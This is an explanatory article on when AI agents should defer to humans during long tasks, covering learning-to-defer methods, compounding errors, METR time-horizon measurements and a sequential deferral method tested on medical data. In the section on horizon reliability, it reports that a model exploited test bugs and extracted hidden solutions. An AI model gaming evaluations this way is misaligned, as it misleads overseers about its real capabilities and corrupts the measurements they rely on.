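# Deferring to Humans over Long Tasks: When an AI System Should Hand Over, and What Human Intervention Costs

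## From deferring one decision to deferring over a long task

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files, running programs, filling in forms and sending messages. At almost any point it could continue alone or involve a person. *Deferral* means handing a decision, or control of the task for one or more steps, to a human. A *deferral policy* is the rule that determines whether the system acts or defers in each situation and at each step. Researchers studied deferral long before such agents existed, mostly for single decisions, such as those about one X-ray or one email. Most of the vocabulary comes from that simpler problem, whose solution can be written in one line.

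### A single decision

Suppose a system is about to book an invoice to an account. On invoices of this kind, the system is wrong 8% of the time and an accountant 2% of the time. An error costs the company 100 units, and consulting the accountant costs a fee of 5. The expected loss from errors is 8 if the system acts and 2 if the accountant decides. Deferring therefore saves 6 for a fee of 5, so the system should defer. It should act instead if the fee rises to 7, or if the fee stays at 5 but an error costs only 50, because the saving then falls to 3.

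In general, with c for the fee:

defer when E[loss of the system's choice] − E[loss of the human's choice] ≥ c

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states this as a lemma and calls it Chow's rule, after Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. Both expectations are for the case at hand. An accountant who beats the system on average may still do worse on invoices in a foreign currency, and the system should keep those decisions.

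Someone also has to quantify the burden of interrupting people. Horvitz addressed this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) with LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that scanned the email a user had just opened and offered to add meetings to the calendar. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in the appointment. Each option had one utility if the user wanted the service and another if not, and the program picked the option with the highest expected utility.

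In a made-up example, acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth 0.4 and 0.8 in those two cases, and asking is worth 0.8 and 0.6. The program does best on average by doing nothing when the probability that the user wants the action is below one third, asking when it is between one third and three quarters, and acting when it is higher. If the user is deep in other work, an unwanted calendar window does more harm, so the program needs a higher probability before it acts. Horvitz also measured how long users spent on a message before opening the calendar. They spent longer on longer messages, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those. A constant penalty of 5 doesn't account for these differences.

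### Learning when to pass a case on

LookOut relied on utilities or thresholds that its designers or users supplied. In *learning to defer*, a model learns from data which cases to pass on. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the name in *Predict Responsibly*. Their model either makes a prediction or outputs PASS, and after a PASS an outside decision-maker, who may have information that the model lacks, decides the case. Training minimises the sum of the model's loss on the cases it keeps and the decision-maker's loss on the cases it passes on, plus an optional penalty for each PASS.

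Whether to defer therefore depends as much on the person's weaknesses as on the model's. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that detects melanoma but is poor at spotting the non-pigmented kind. If the model deferred whenever it was uncertain, it would send those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at diagnosing them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

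Older methods that follow Chow, known as rejection learning, ignore who picks up the case and assign a fixed penalty to declining. Madras and colleagues proved that this is the special case of learning to defer in which the human's loss never varies. If the accountant errs on exactly 2% of every kind of invoice, the expected loss from deferring is always 7, so the system can decide from its own confidence alone, acting above 93% and deferring below it. Real people's error rates are rarely this uniform. The experiments in *Predict Responsibly* used simulated decision-makers (one accurate, one strongly biased, one inconsistent) on partly synthetic data, so they are decent evidence that the method can exploit a pattern in human error but weak evidence about actual doctors or judges.

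In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) pair a classifier with a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or an expert makes each prediction. When all errors count equally and there is no penalty for asking the expert, the best rejector defers if the expert is at least as likely to be right on that case as the classifier's best answer. It is easy to add a penalty for asking, which can vary by case.

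They also explain why the classifier and the rejector should be trained together. Suppose the data contain two groups, the expert handles the larger one perfectly, and the classifier can only draw straight-line boundaries. A classifier trained alone tries to fit both groups and fits neither. If it is trained with the rejector, it can leave the larger group to the expert and use its limited capacity on the smaller one.

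Retraining is often not an option when the system runs on a large pretrained model, because it can be prohibitively expensive. Soen and colleagues therefore work on the post-hoc version, which keeps the model fixed and learns only the deferral rule. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) calls this the two-stage setting and extends it to several experts, some of which may be other models. One of its cost formulas multiplies an expert's error by a weight and adds a fixed fee. The accountant example is the case where the weight is 100 and the fee is 5.

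### From separate cases to a task

In all of these set-ups, what the system does with one case doesn't affect which case comes next. A content-moderation queue is roughly like this, because whether the filter removes a post or sends it to a human moderator hardly affects what the next user uploads. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the study of agents that learn to act by trial and error, uses the term *contextual bandit* for such problems, where each choice affects only the reward for the present case.

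Now suppose an agent has to prepare a company's quarterly report. It must find the right sales ledger, settle what counts as revenue, convert currencies, reconcile the totals, draw the charts, write the commentary and send the result to the board. Say this takes forty steps. A task's *horizon* is the number of steps it takes, or how long it runs.

The usual model for a job like this is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). Its *states* describe where the task stands: which files the agent has collected, which definitions it has adopted, what the draft contains, and how many days remain. Its *actions* are what the agent can do in each state. *Transition probabilities* give the chance that an action leads from one state to another. *Rewards*, or costs when they are negative, are assigned to what happens at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action,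 so the state must record any past information that still matters, such as which ledger the figures came from.

A *policy* is a mapping from states to actions. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes the agent's job as finding a policy that maximises some long-run measure of reward. When the number of steps is finite, the best action can depend on how many remain. The best response to doubts about the ledger may be different in the first week than an hour before the board meets.

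The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from that state onward:

V(s) = E[ rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ ], starting from state s at step t and following the policy until the last step n

Many versions multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that they count for less. If the factor is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and *Reinforcement Learning* calls such an agent completely myopic. Similarly, a *myopic rule* for deferral is based only on the loss at the current step.

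*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) adds deferral to this model as another action the system can choose. When the system defers, the human expert's policy acts for that step. In the paper's medical setting, a system might recommend that a patient stay on a pill while the clinician would switch to an injection. The paper criticises earlier learning-to-defer methods as myopic because they treat every deferral as a separate event, and the quarterly report illustrates the problem with doing so.

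**An action changes the states that follow.** Suppose the agent picks the wrong ledger 8% of the time and the controller, the company's head of accounting, 2% of the time. Asking the controller costs 5. A wrong ledger does no damage on the day it is chosen, but causes a loss of 100 when the board receives false figures. A myopic rule, which counts only immediate losses, never defers, because the immediate loss is zero either way and asking adds a fee. The value of the starting state includes the later loss. It is −8 if the agent chooses, and −2 − 5 = −7 if the controller chooses and the agent does the rest without further error. The margin of 1 is the same as in the invoice example, but here the loss comes weeks after the decision that causes it. This arithmetic ignores the fact that an early mistake can also spoil later steps that would otherwise have gone well. Joshi and colleagues warn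 that deferring too late can lead to irreversible harm, while deferring too early may load the expert with needless work.

**A deferral now changes the need for later ones.** Once the controller has confirmed the ledger and explained what counts as revenue, several questions that would have come up at reconciliation no longer arise. Later human review also affects whether an earlier deferral is worthwhile. Suppose the finance director will review the draft anyway and will catch half of all ledger errors in time, at no extra cost. A wrong ledger then has an expected cost of 50, and the early question to the controller saves only 3, less than the 5 it costs to ask. So the agent cannot evaluate a deferral without some assumption about who will make the later decisions. Joshi and colleagues include such an assumption by treating the future as a mixture of steps that the system takes and steps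 that the expert takes.

Adding up a fixed fee over many steps does not by itself overturn the one-step rule. If all forty steps were separate copies of the invoice decision, the agent should defer at every one, because it would pay 200 in fees and save 240, for a net gain of 40. But a person has limited time. If the controller will answer only ten questions this month, the agent should keep them for the steps where they save most, and it may have to decide a step with a margin of 1 on its own. Each question then has an opportunity cost on top of the fee, because it crowds out a better one. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the same point about language models backed by a limited supply of experts, where limited capacity makes the cost of deferral depend on the current state. Passing control back and forth can also have a cost, separate from the time the person spends in charge.

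The human error rate may also depend on which cases the system defers. Most learning-to-defer work assumes that people are equally accurate whatever the system sends them. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) challenges this assumption for tasks in which some classes are much rarer than others. Deferral methods tend to send people a disproportionate share of the rare, difficult cases, and the study's participants became less accurate on whichever class made up most of the deferred cases. The paper's exploratory analysis suggests this was most likely because the mix of cases differed from what participants expected. If the same happens in long tasks, the accountant's 2% error rate depends partly on the deferral policy, and an estimate made before the policy is in use could be wrong.

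### What the person is asked to do

So far "defer" has meant that a human makes the decision. In practice an agent can involve people in several ways, some far more demanding than others. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents by the role left to the user. An *operator* does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work. A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, and an *observer* can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. To illustrate the differences, the essay follows one agent through all five levels with the same request for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

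The lightest involvement is *answering a question*. The agent asks for a piece of information it lacks and keeps control of the task. Such a *clarification request* is typical of the consultant's role. For example, the agent asks which strands of the literature deserve a closer look, then carries on. The test for whether to ask resembles the one-step rule. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), a system picks an expert and can also buy advice for that expert to use. For a given expert, a source of advice beats no advice exactly when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the source's fee. The agent can use the same comparison to decide whether to ask, with itself as the expert and the controller as the adviser. Economists and decision theorists call the expected reduction in loss the *value of information*.

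In *approving an action*, the agent proposes the action and the person decides whether to allow it. In the essay's example, an agent working under an approver chooses a casual, bullet-pointed report and asks for confirmation, whereas an agent working with a consultant may ask what the user wants from the format. Answering yes or no takes the person less effort than describing what they want, but the agent learns less from it, especially when the answer is no.

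*Taking control* goes furthest, since the person does the work for one or more steps. A collaborator can do this at any time, for instance when they see the agent loop endlessly through a paper search or invent references. A consultant may be unable to take over and have to pause the agent and send instructions instead. The person, rather than the agent, initiates many takeovers. *Intervention* is the broader term for any human action that changes the course of the task, including use of the off-switch, whether or not the system requested it.

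According to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. The designer decides which kinds of user involvement are available, and the deferral policy chooses among them at each step. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action interrupts the user forty times during the quarterly report, even at steps where it gains little from doing so. An agent whose user is only an observer never defers. The essay concedes that this can be right when the material is so complex that users would introduce errors the agent would have avoided.

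The essay leaves open when an agent should consult its user, and how to stop approval from turning into rubber-stamping. If an accountant approves every booking without reading it, their error rate is in effect the system's own 8%. Deferral then saves nothing, and the company still pays the 5.

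## How errors accumulate over a long task

The agent that prepares the quarterly report can make an error at any of forty steps. In the simplest model of such a task, each step has the same probability p of success, regardless of what happened earlier, and a single error makes the whole task fail. The probability of completing n steps without an error is then pⁿ. An agent with a 98% chance of success at each step completes a 50-step task with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the probability is about 61%.

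Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve for n to get the longest task that an agent can complete with probability s:

H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of s = 50%, the feasible task length H is about 34 steps at 98% per-step accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of short questions, but it makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

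The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the agent never repairs one. Agents sometimes notice that a total is off and go back to fix it, which makes the formula too pessimistic. On the other hand, one error may make the next more likely, in which case a task that has gone slightly wrong tends to get much worse.

### Repairing errors

If the agent immediately catches and fixes half of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors drops from 2% to 1% per step, and the chance of success over 50 steps rises from 36% to 61%. Making half as many errors in the first place would have the same effect.

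An agent may also discover an error many steps later. Suppose an agent working from the wrong ledger has a 20% chance at each step of noticing the error and fixing everything it affected, and the chance of a new error is 2% per step. The chance that the work is correct then levels off at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or about 91%, and is almost the same after 50 steps as after 500. If the repair chance is only 2% per step, the work is correct about 57% of the time after 50 steps, and closer to 50% of the time in longer tasks. When nobody can undo the error, for instance because the agent has already emailed false figures to the board, the repair chance is zero and the chance that the work is correct is again pⁿ.

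People can also repair errors. If the controller reviews the work after step 25 of 50 and fixes every error, only the remaining 25 steps can spoil the result, and the chance of success is 0.98²⁵, or 60%. This one review helps almost as much as halving the agent's error rate throughout the task. A later review would leave fewer steps unchecked but give the controller more to redo, so the best time for it depends on how fast the repair work grows.

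### Errors that cause more errors

To test whether the error rate stays constant, Sinha and colleagues gave language models a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

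The main experiment used models from two families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. This could be because the model has more text to handle, or because that text contains its own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. The more errors they planted, the further accuracy fell. They call this *self-conditioning*, and their explanation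 is that a model trained to produce likely continuations of a text will continue a text containing many errors with more errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled 100 turns of correct history almost perfectly, but they also got worse when the history contained errors.

"Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, did not have this problem. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate after a history of all wrong answers as after a correct history. Deleting old turns also helped a model without thinking, but an agent can only delete information it no longer needs. Telling models to recheck their total at every turn worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first but filled their context window sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

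These experiments tested 2025 models on an artificial task, and the result for thinking models suggests that newer agents may be less affected. To study more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning was present in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text game). In one case, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers concede that deciding which steps in such tasks are wrong is a matter of judgement.

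If a single error ruins the task, self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of success, because it only starts after the first error. It matters when the damage from errors adds up, or when someone could still repair the work. For example, an agent that errs on 2% of steps until its first mistake and on 10% afterwards would have a 36% chance of a flawless 50-step run, the same as if its error rate stayed at 2%. But it would make about 2.5 errors on average, compared with 1 at the constant rate.

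Suppose this agent makes its first mistake at step 5. If nobody intervenes, it will make another 4.5 errors on average in the remaining 45 steps. If a person fixes the mistake and removes it from the agent's record, so that the error rate returns to 2%, the agent will make 2.1 more errors on average, which is 2.4 fewer than without the intervention.

### Why one slip can cost so much

Researchers in *imitation learning* studied a similar problem long before language-model agents existed. An imitation learner learns a task from recordings of an expert, for example by matching a human driver's steering to the view of the road. The recordings contain only the situations that good driving leads to. Once the learner drifts onto the verge, the expert has never shown it what to do, and its behavior may be unpredictable.

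Ross and Bagnell derived a bound on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice at a given step, measured in the states that the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The learner's first slip happens at any particular step with probability at most ε. In the worst case it never finds its way back and pays the full cost of 1 at that step and every later one. Over a task of T steps, the expected extra cost is then at most

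ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

which is on the order of εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the sum is about 5. If each slip cost only the step on which it happened, the total would be εT, or 0.1. Doubling the length of the task doubles εT but quadruples εT².

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each state the learner reached, and the learner trains on these corrections together with the earlier examples. The error rate ε now covers the states that the learner's own actions lead to, including the verge of the road. If a slip adds at most u to the cost before a competent driver is back on course, the total extra cost over T steps is about uεT, which grows only in proportion to T. But if a slip can ruin the rest of the task, u can be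 as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. Expert corrections therefore help most when recovery is possible. In the paper's experiments, DAgger did better than earlier methods at learning a racing game from a human player and Super Mario Bros. from a near-optimal planning program.

Both are worst-case bounds, and a real learner may do far better. A language-model agent has also been trained on much more than one expert's recordings. Still, the bounds help explain why an intervention can be worth much more than fixing a single error. A person who puts the agent back on course at step t prevents an error at that step and possibly at all T − t steps after it. If the accountant's correction also prevents errors in ten later bookings, an agent following a myopic rule that counts only the present booking will ask for help too rarely.

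### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

So far, we have measured length in steps, but the steps in a real software project are hard to count. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled human needs to complete it. It has agents attempt software tasks and fits a curve to their success rates. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, and that agents usually finish a task several times faster than people.

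Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the independent-error model carries over to these data, with human minutes in place of steps. The agent then has a constant chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, and its 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. With T₅₀ for the 50% horizon, the chance of success at length t is

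S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

The 80% horizon is therefore ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord thought the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's curve, with one fewer parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

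People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At such a rate, success would halve with each additional hour and a half, so fewer than 1 in 200 attempts would succeed at twelve hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Humans may be better at repairing their errors, but Ord points out that the same pattern would appear if the group mixed people of different ability.

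The 0.322 ratio is easy to check. Ord gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives an 80% horizon of over three hours, but this figure is less well sourced.

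| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | METR's 80% horizon | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5.2 h | over 3 h | about 0.2 |

The constant rate predicts too long an 80% horizon for all four models. The discrepancy for Mythos Preview alone would be weak evidence against a constant rate, since a true 50% horizon of 9 or 10 hours would remove it. An overestimate for all four is stronger evidence, but the four results are not independent because METR tested the models on overlapping sets of tasks.

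In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant failure rate because of a set of fits with the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), whose extra parameter k lets the rate change during a task. The rate is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, while humans had about 0.37. At k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, somewhat lower than the ratios in the table.

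### Hard tasks or late failures

An agent's failure rate can appear to fall as tasks get longer even if it is constant within every task, so the curve does not show that an agent becomes safer to leave alone the longer it has been working. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of ten. The average success rate is 72% for one-hour tasks. A constant rate would bring it down to 26% at four hours, but it only falls to 41%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier kind of task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that it applies to the curves METR uses. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of constant failure rates can produce the whole curve, and so can failure rates that rise during each task.

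Tasks of similar length differ a lot in difficulty. METR reports that among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solves the mixed ones half the time, its overall success rate is 50%, and two runs of the same task both succeed in about 42% of cases. If all the tasks were equally hard, the same success rate would make both runs succeed 25% of the time.

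Zhao uses repeated runs of this kind to estimate how much of the curve's shape comes from differences between tasks. After allowing for these differences, Zhao finds no evidence in METR's data that the failure rate falls within a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, the estimates suggest a rising rate, as one would expect if errors compound. The newer release gives a weaker result, which disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed humans on. The estimates also rely on assumptions that these data cannot test, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A rising rate could also simply mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. Researchers would have to run the same task repeatedly at several lengths to settle this.

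If most failures come from tasks that the agent can't do at all, the important decision in a deferral policy is which tasks to give the agent. Checking halfway through a task that it always solves wastes the controller's time. If errors instead compound within tasks, checks along the way are worth more.

Internal figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also suggest that success depends on more than a task's length. In October 2026, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, and agents would have completed only about 21% of the longer tasks. The longer tasks may have been a different kind of work, which clearly affected success. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training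 runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

### How far the horizons can be trusted

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used for Mythos Preview. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder. The uncertainty is large even below that limit. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

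Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting bugs and extracting hidden solutions more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model's 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how the testers treated those attempts, and METR considered none of these values reliable.

METR has since moved to a suite with longer tasks, and published new results in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

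METR's test tasks differ from ordinary work even when they are long, because they are self-contained and mostly have answers that a program can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay based partly on OpenAI's internal data, argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

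A company deciding how long an agent may work unattended usually needs a success rate far above 50%, and at high success rates the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes if its failure rate is constant, but only about two minutes on a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure them accurately.

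## Deferring now or one step later

An agent that doesn't ask the controller at step 7 can often still ask at step 8, and this can make it better to wait. Suppose the agent has to decide what counts as revenue and gets it wrong 10% of the time. A wrong definition costs 100 if it reaches the board. The controller charges 5 for an answer and is always right. Asking now is better than never asking, because it prevents an expected loss of 10 for a fee of 5. But suppose the agent would notice 60% of its wrong definitions at the next step, when the controller could still correct them for 5. Waiting then costs 0.1 × (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 100) = 4.30 on average. That is less than 5, so the agent should carry on and ask only if it notices a problem.

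*Sequential Learning-to-Defer*, the method that Joshi and colleagues propose, makes this comparison at every step. In one possible future the system makes the present decision, and in the other the human does. Both futures then continue with the same mix of acting and deferring, so any difference in value comes from who decides now:

A = E[ r + V(s′) ] if the system chooses the action

D = E[ r + V(s′) ] if the human chooses the action

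Here r is the reward at this step, s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the value of that state under the future mix. A system that knew all the transition probabilities should defer whenever D − A is greater than the fee c.

The value V(s′) depends on who will make the later decisions, which is not yet known. *Backward induction* solves this by starting at the last step, where only immediate rewards need to be compared because nothing follows. This comparison determines who should decide in each state at that step, and therefore what each of those states is worth. The method uses these values to make the comparison for the step before, and repeats the process back to the first step.

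### A five-step example

Suppose a laboratory run has five steps, one per day, and each successful day yields data worth 1. At each step, the system has a 0.1 probability of contaminating the sample, while the human never does. Contamination is visible at once and ends all further reward. Each deferral to the human subtracts 0.3 from the total reward.

On day 5, only that day's reward is at stake. Deferring would save 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 on average, which is less than the fee, so the system acts, and reaching day 5 is worth 0.9. On day 4, a slip would lose that day's reward and the 0.9 expected from day 5. The stake is 1.9 and deferring would save 0.19, so the system acts again. Deferring becomes worthwhile once the stake exceeds 3, where the saving equals the fee of 0.3, and this happens on days 1 and 2.

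Now suppose the five steps produce a report, which is worth 4 if every step succeeds and nothing otherwise. At step 5 the whole 4 is at stake, so the system defers, and reaching step 5 is worth 4 − 0.3 = 3.7. At step 4 a slip would lose the 3.7, so the system defers there too. The stake falls by 0.3 with each earlier step, and at step 1 it is only 2.8, so the system acts.

| Step | At stake in the laboratory run | Best choice | At stake in the report | Best choice |
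|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.14 | defer | 2.80 | act |
| 2 | 3.44 | defer | 3.10 | defer |
| 3 | 2.71 | act | 3.40 | defer |
| 4 | 1.90 | act | 3.70 | defer |
| 5 | 1.00 | act | 4.00 | defer |

In the laboratory run, the best policy has a value of 3.84, compared with 3.69 for never deferring and 3.50 for always deferring. In the report, the best policy has a value of 2.52, compared with 2.36 for never deferring and 2.50 for always deferring. A myopic rule never defers in the laboratory run, because it counts a saving of only 0.1 each day. In the report, it defers only at the last step, which gives a value of 2.43.

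The system's skill, the human's skill and the fee are the same in both tasks. Only the timing of the rewards differs, and because of it the system should defer early in the laboratory run and late in the report. A slip on day 1 of the laboratory run loses five days of data, while a slip on day 5 loses one. In the report, a slip at any point loses the reward of 4, but after an early slip the system avoids the later fees, so it is better to take a risk before paying for help than after.

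The margins in the report example are small and depend on the details. The system should defer at every step if the final reward is 5, but only at the last step if it is 3.2. The result also depends on the system being able to see that it has slipped. If it couldn't, it would keep asking for help with a worthless report, so acting first would save no fees, and always deferring, at 2.50, would be the best policy.

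The assumption that nobody can repair a slip matters even more. Suppose the human could redo a failed step for the same fee of 0.3. The system would then try every step itself and call the human only after a slip, so the fee would average 0.03 per step. The laboratory run would be worth 4.85 and the report 3.85, far more than under any policy where the system must decide beforehand whether to defer. So deferring in advance makes sense mainly for errors that are hard to see or undo.

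The example subtracts the fees for future deferrals from the value of each state. Joshi and colleagues' printed equations subtract the fee c for the present deferral but not for later ones. A system that followed them literally would defer at all five steps of the report, for a value of 2.50 instead of 2.52. The difference is tiny here but would grow with the fee and the number of deferrals.

### When the odds are uncertain

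The example gives the system the exact probability that it will slip, but in medicine nobody knows exactly how likely a drug is to work for a patient in a given state. Joshi and colleagues estimate such probabilities from records of what clinicians did and what happened next. For safety reasons, they don't let the system experiment on patients.

If a treatment worked for two of the three patients who received it, its true success rate might be 67%, but it could easily be 40% or 90%. The method therefore draws 200 complete sets of transition probabilities and rewards that are plausible given the records. It compares acting with deferring in each of them, and defers if

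P( D − A > c ) > τ

where P is the share of the 200 sets in which the human's decision is better by more than c, and τ is a threshold. If the human's decision is better by more than c in 70 of them, the share is 0.35. The system then defers at τ = 0.2 and acts at τ = 0.4. The procedure repeats the calculation on resampled versions of the records, starting from a policy that never defers and updating it as it goes.

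The fee and the threshold both control how readily the system defers. "Deferring to Humans over Long Tasks" suggests that specialists set the fee, and that it be lower for intensive care than for the treatment of chronic disease. But the threshold applies only to how likely the human is to do better, not to how much better. Suppose the fee is 5, and deferral would prevent a loss of 100 in 10% of the sets and make no difference in the rest. The average saving is 10, so deferral is worth the fee. But P is only 0.1, so a system with τ = 0.2 would act. A lower threshold would catch this case, but it would also trigger deferrals where the human is slightly better in a few sets and much worse in the others. Averaging D − A over all 200 sets would avoid both problems, at least for a decision-maker who cares only about the average outcome.

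When the system does hand over, it can also tell the clinician why it is unsure. The variance of the final outcome splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each set + variance between the sets' averages

The variance between sets comes from a lack of data, so more records would reduce it, while the variance within a set comes from chance in how the patient responds. In one sample run of each of two simulations, only about 1% of the variance at the first deferral came from a lack of data. A clinician who learns this knows that more records wouldn't help much. The paper suggests that the clinician might consult several colleagues if most of the variance came from a lack of data.

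### Deferring before anything looks wrong

A policy is *pre-emptive* if it defers while the rewards still look good, because letting the system act would make a bad outcome more likely later. To test for this, Joshi and colleagues built a small artificial environment with eight states, two actions and fifteen steps. Every state gives a reward of 1, except state 6, which carries a penalty of 5. They designed the system's policy to choose badly in states 2, 3 and 4, where its actions make it more likely to reach state 6. Between steps 5 and 12, the two actions swap effects and the danger grows, but the system still picks the wrong one.

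With no penalty for handing over, Sequential Learning-to-Defer hands over in states 2, 3 and 4, before any loss. A version based only on the immediate reward waits until state 6, after the loss has occurred. A baseline that plans ahead, but can only hand over permanently and works without information about the human's policy, also waits until state 6.

The researchers then tested the method without live patients, first in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The patient's physiology gradually changes into another patient's over 24 hours, so a policy learned on stable patients becomes less and less suitable. A second learned policy, which sometimes acts at random, stood in for the clinician.

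The other two tests used records of 32,960 people with HIV, covering 14 years on average. In one, the system kept patients on first-line drugs, and deferring meant switching them to second-line treatment. In the other, the system used a first-line therapy typical for one subtype of the virus, and deferring meant using a therapy that clinicians had proposed for patients with a different subtype.

The table gives the total reward for each policy, with the share of steps deferred in brackets. The rewards do not include the fees.

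| Policy | Artificial task | Diabetes simulator | HIV, second-line drugs | HIV, different subtype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | −1.80 | 13.20 | 5.84 | 3.29 |
| Expert alone | 5.49 | 34.24 | 14.12 | 5.63 |
| Sequential Learning-to-Defer | 8.03 (51%) | 36.93 (40%) | 14.79 (34%) | 8.75 (46%) |
| Same, immediate reward only | 5.58 (100%) | 36.82 (41%) | 9.67 (53%) | 4.59 (34%) |
| Same, assuming nothing changes over time | 5.59 (100%) | 34.33 (100%) | 11.02 (63%) | 4.29 (32%) |
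| Same, one set of probabilities instead of 200 | 8.01 (51%) | 36.68 (30%) | 9.31 (52%) | 6.49 (37%) |
| Method of Madras and colleagues | 5.73 (100%) | 35.39 (33%) | 3.33 (40%) | 4.97 (36%) |
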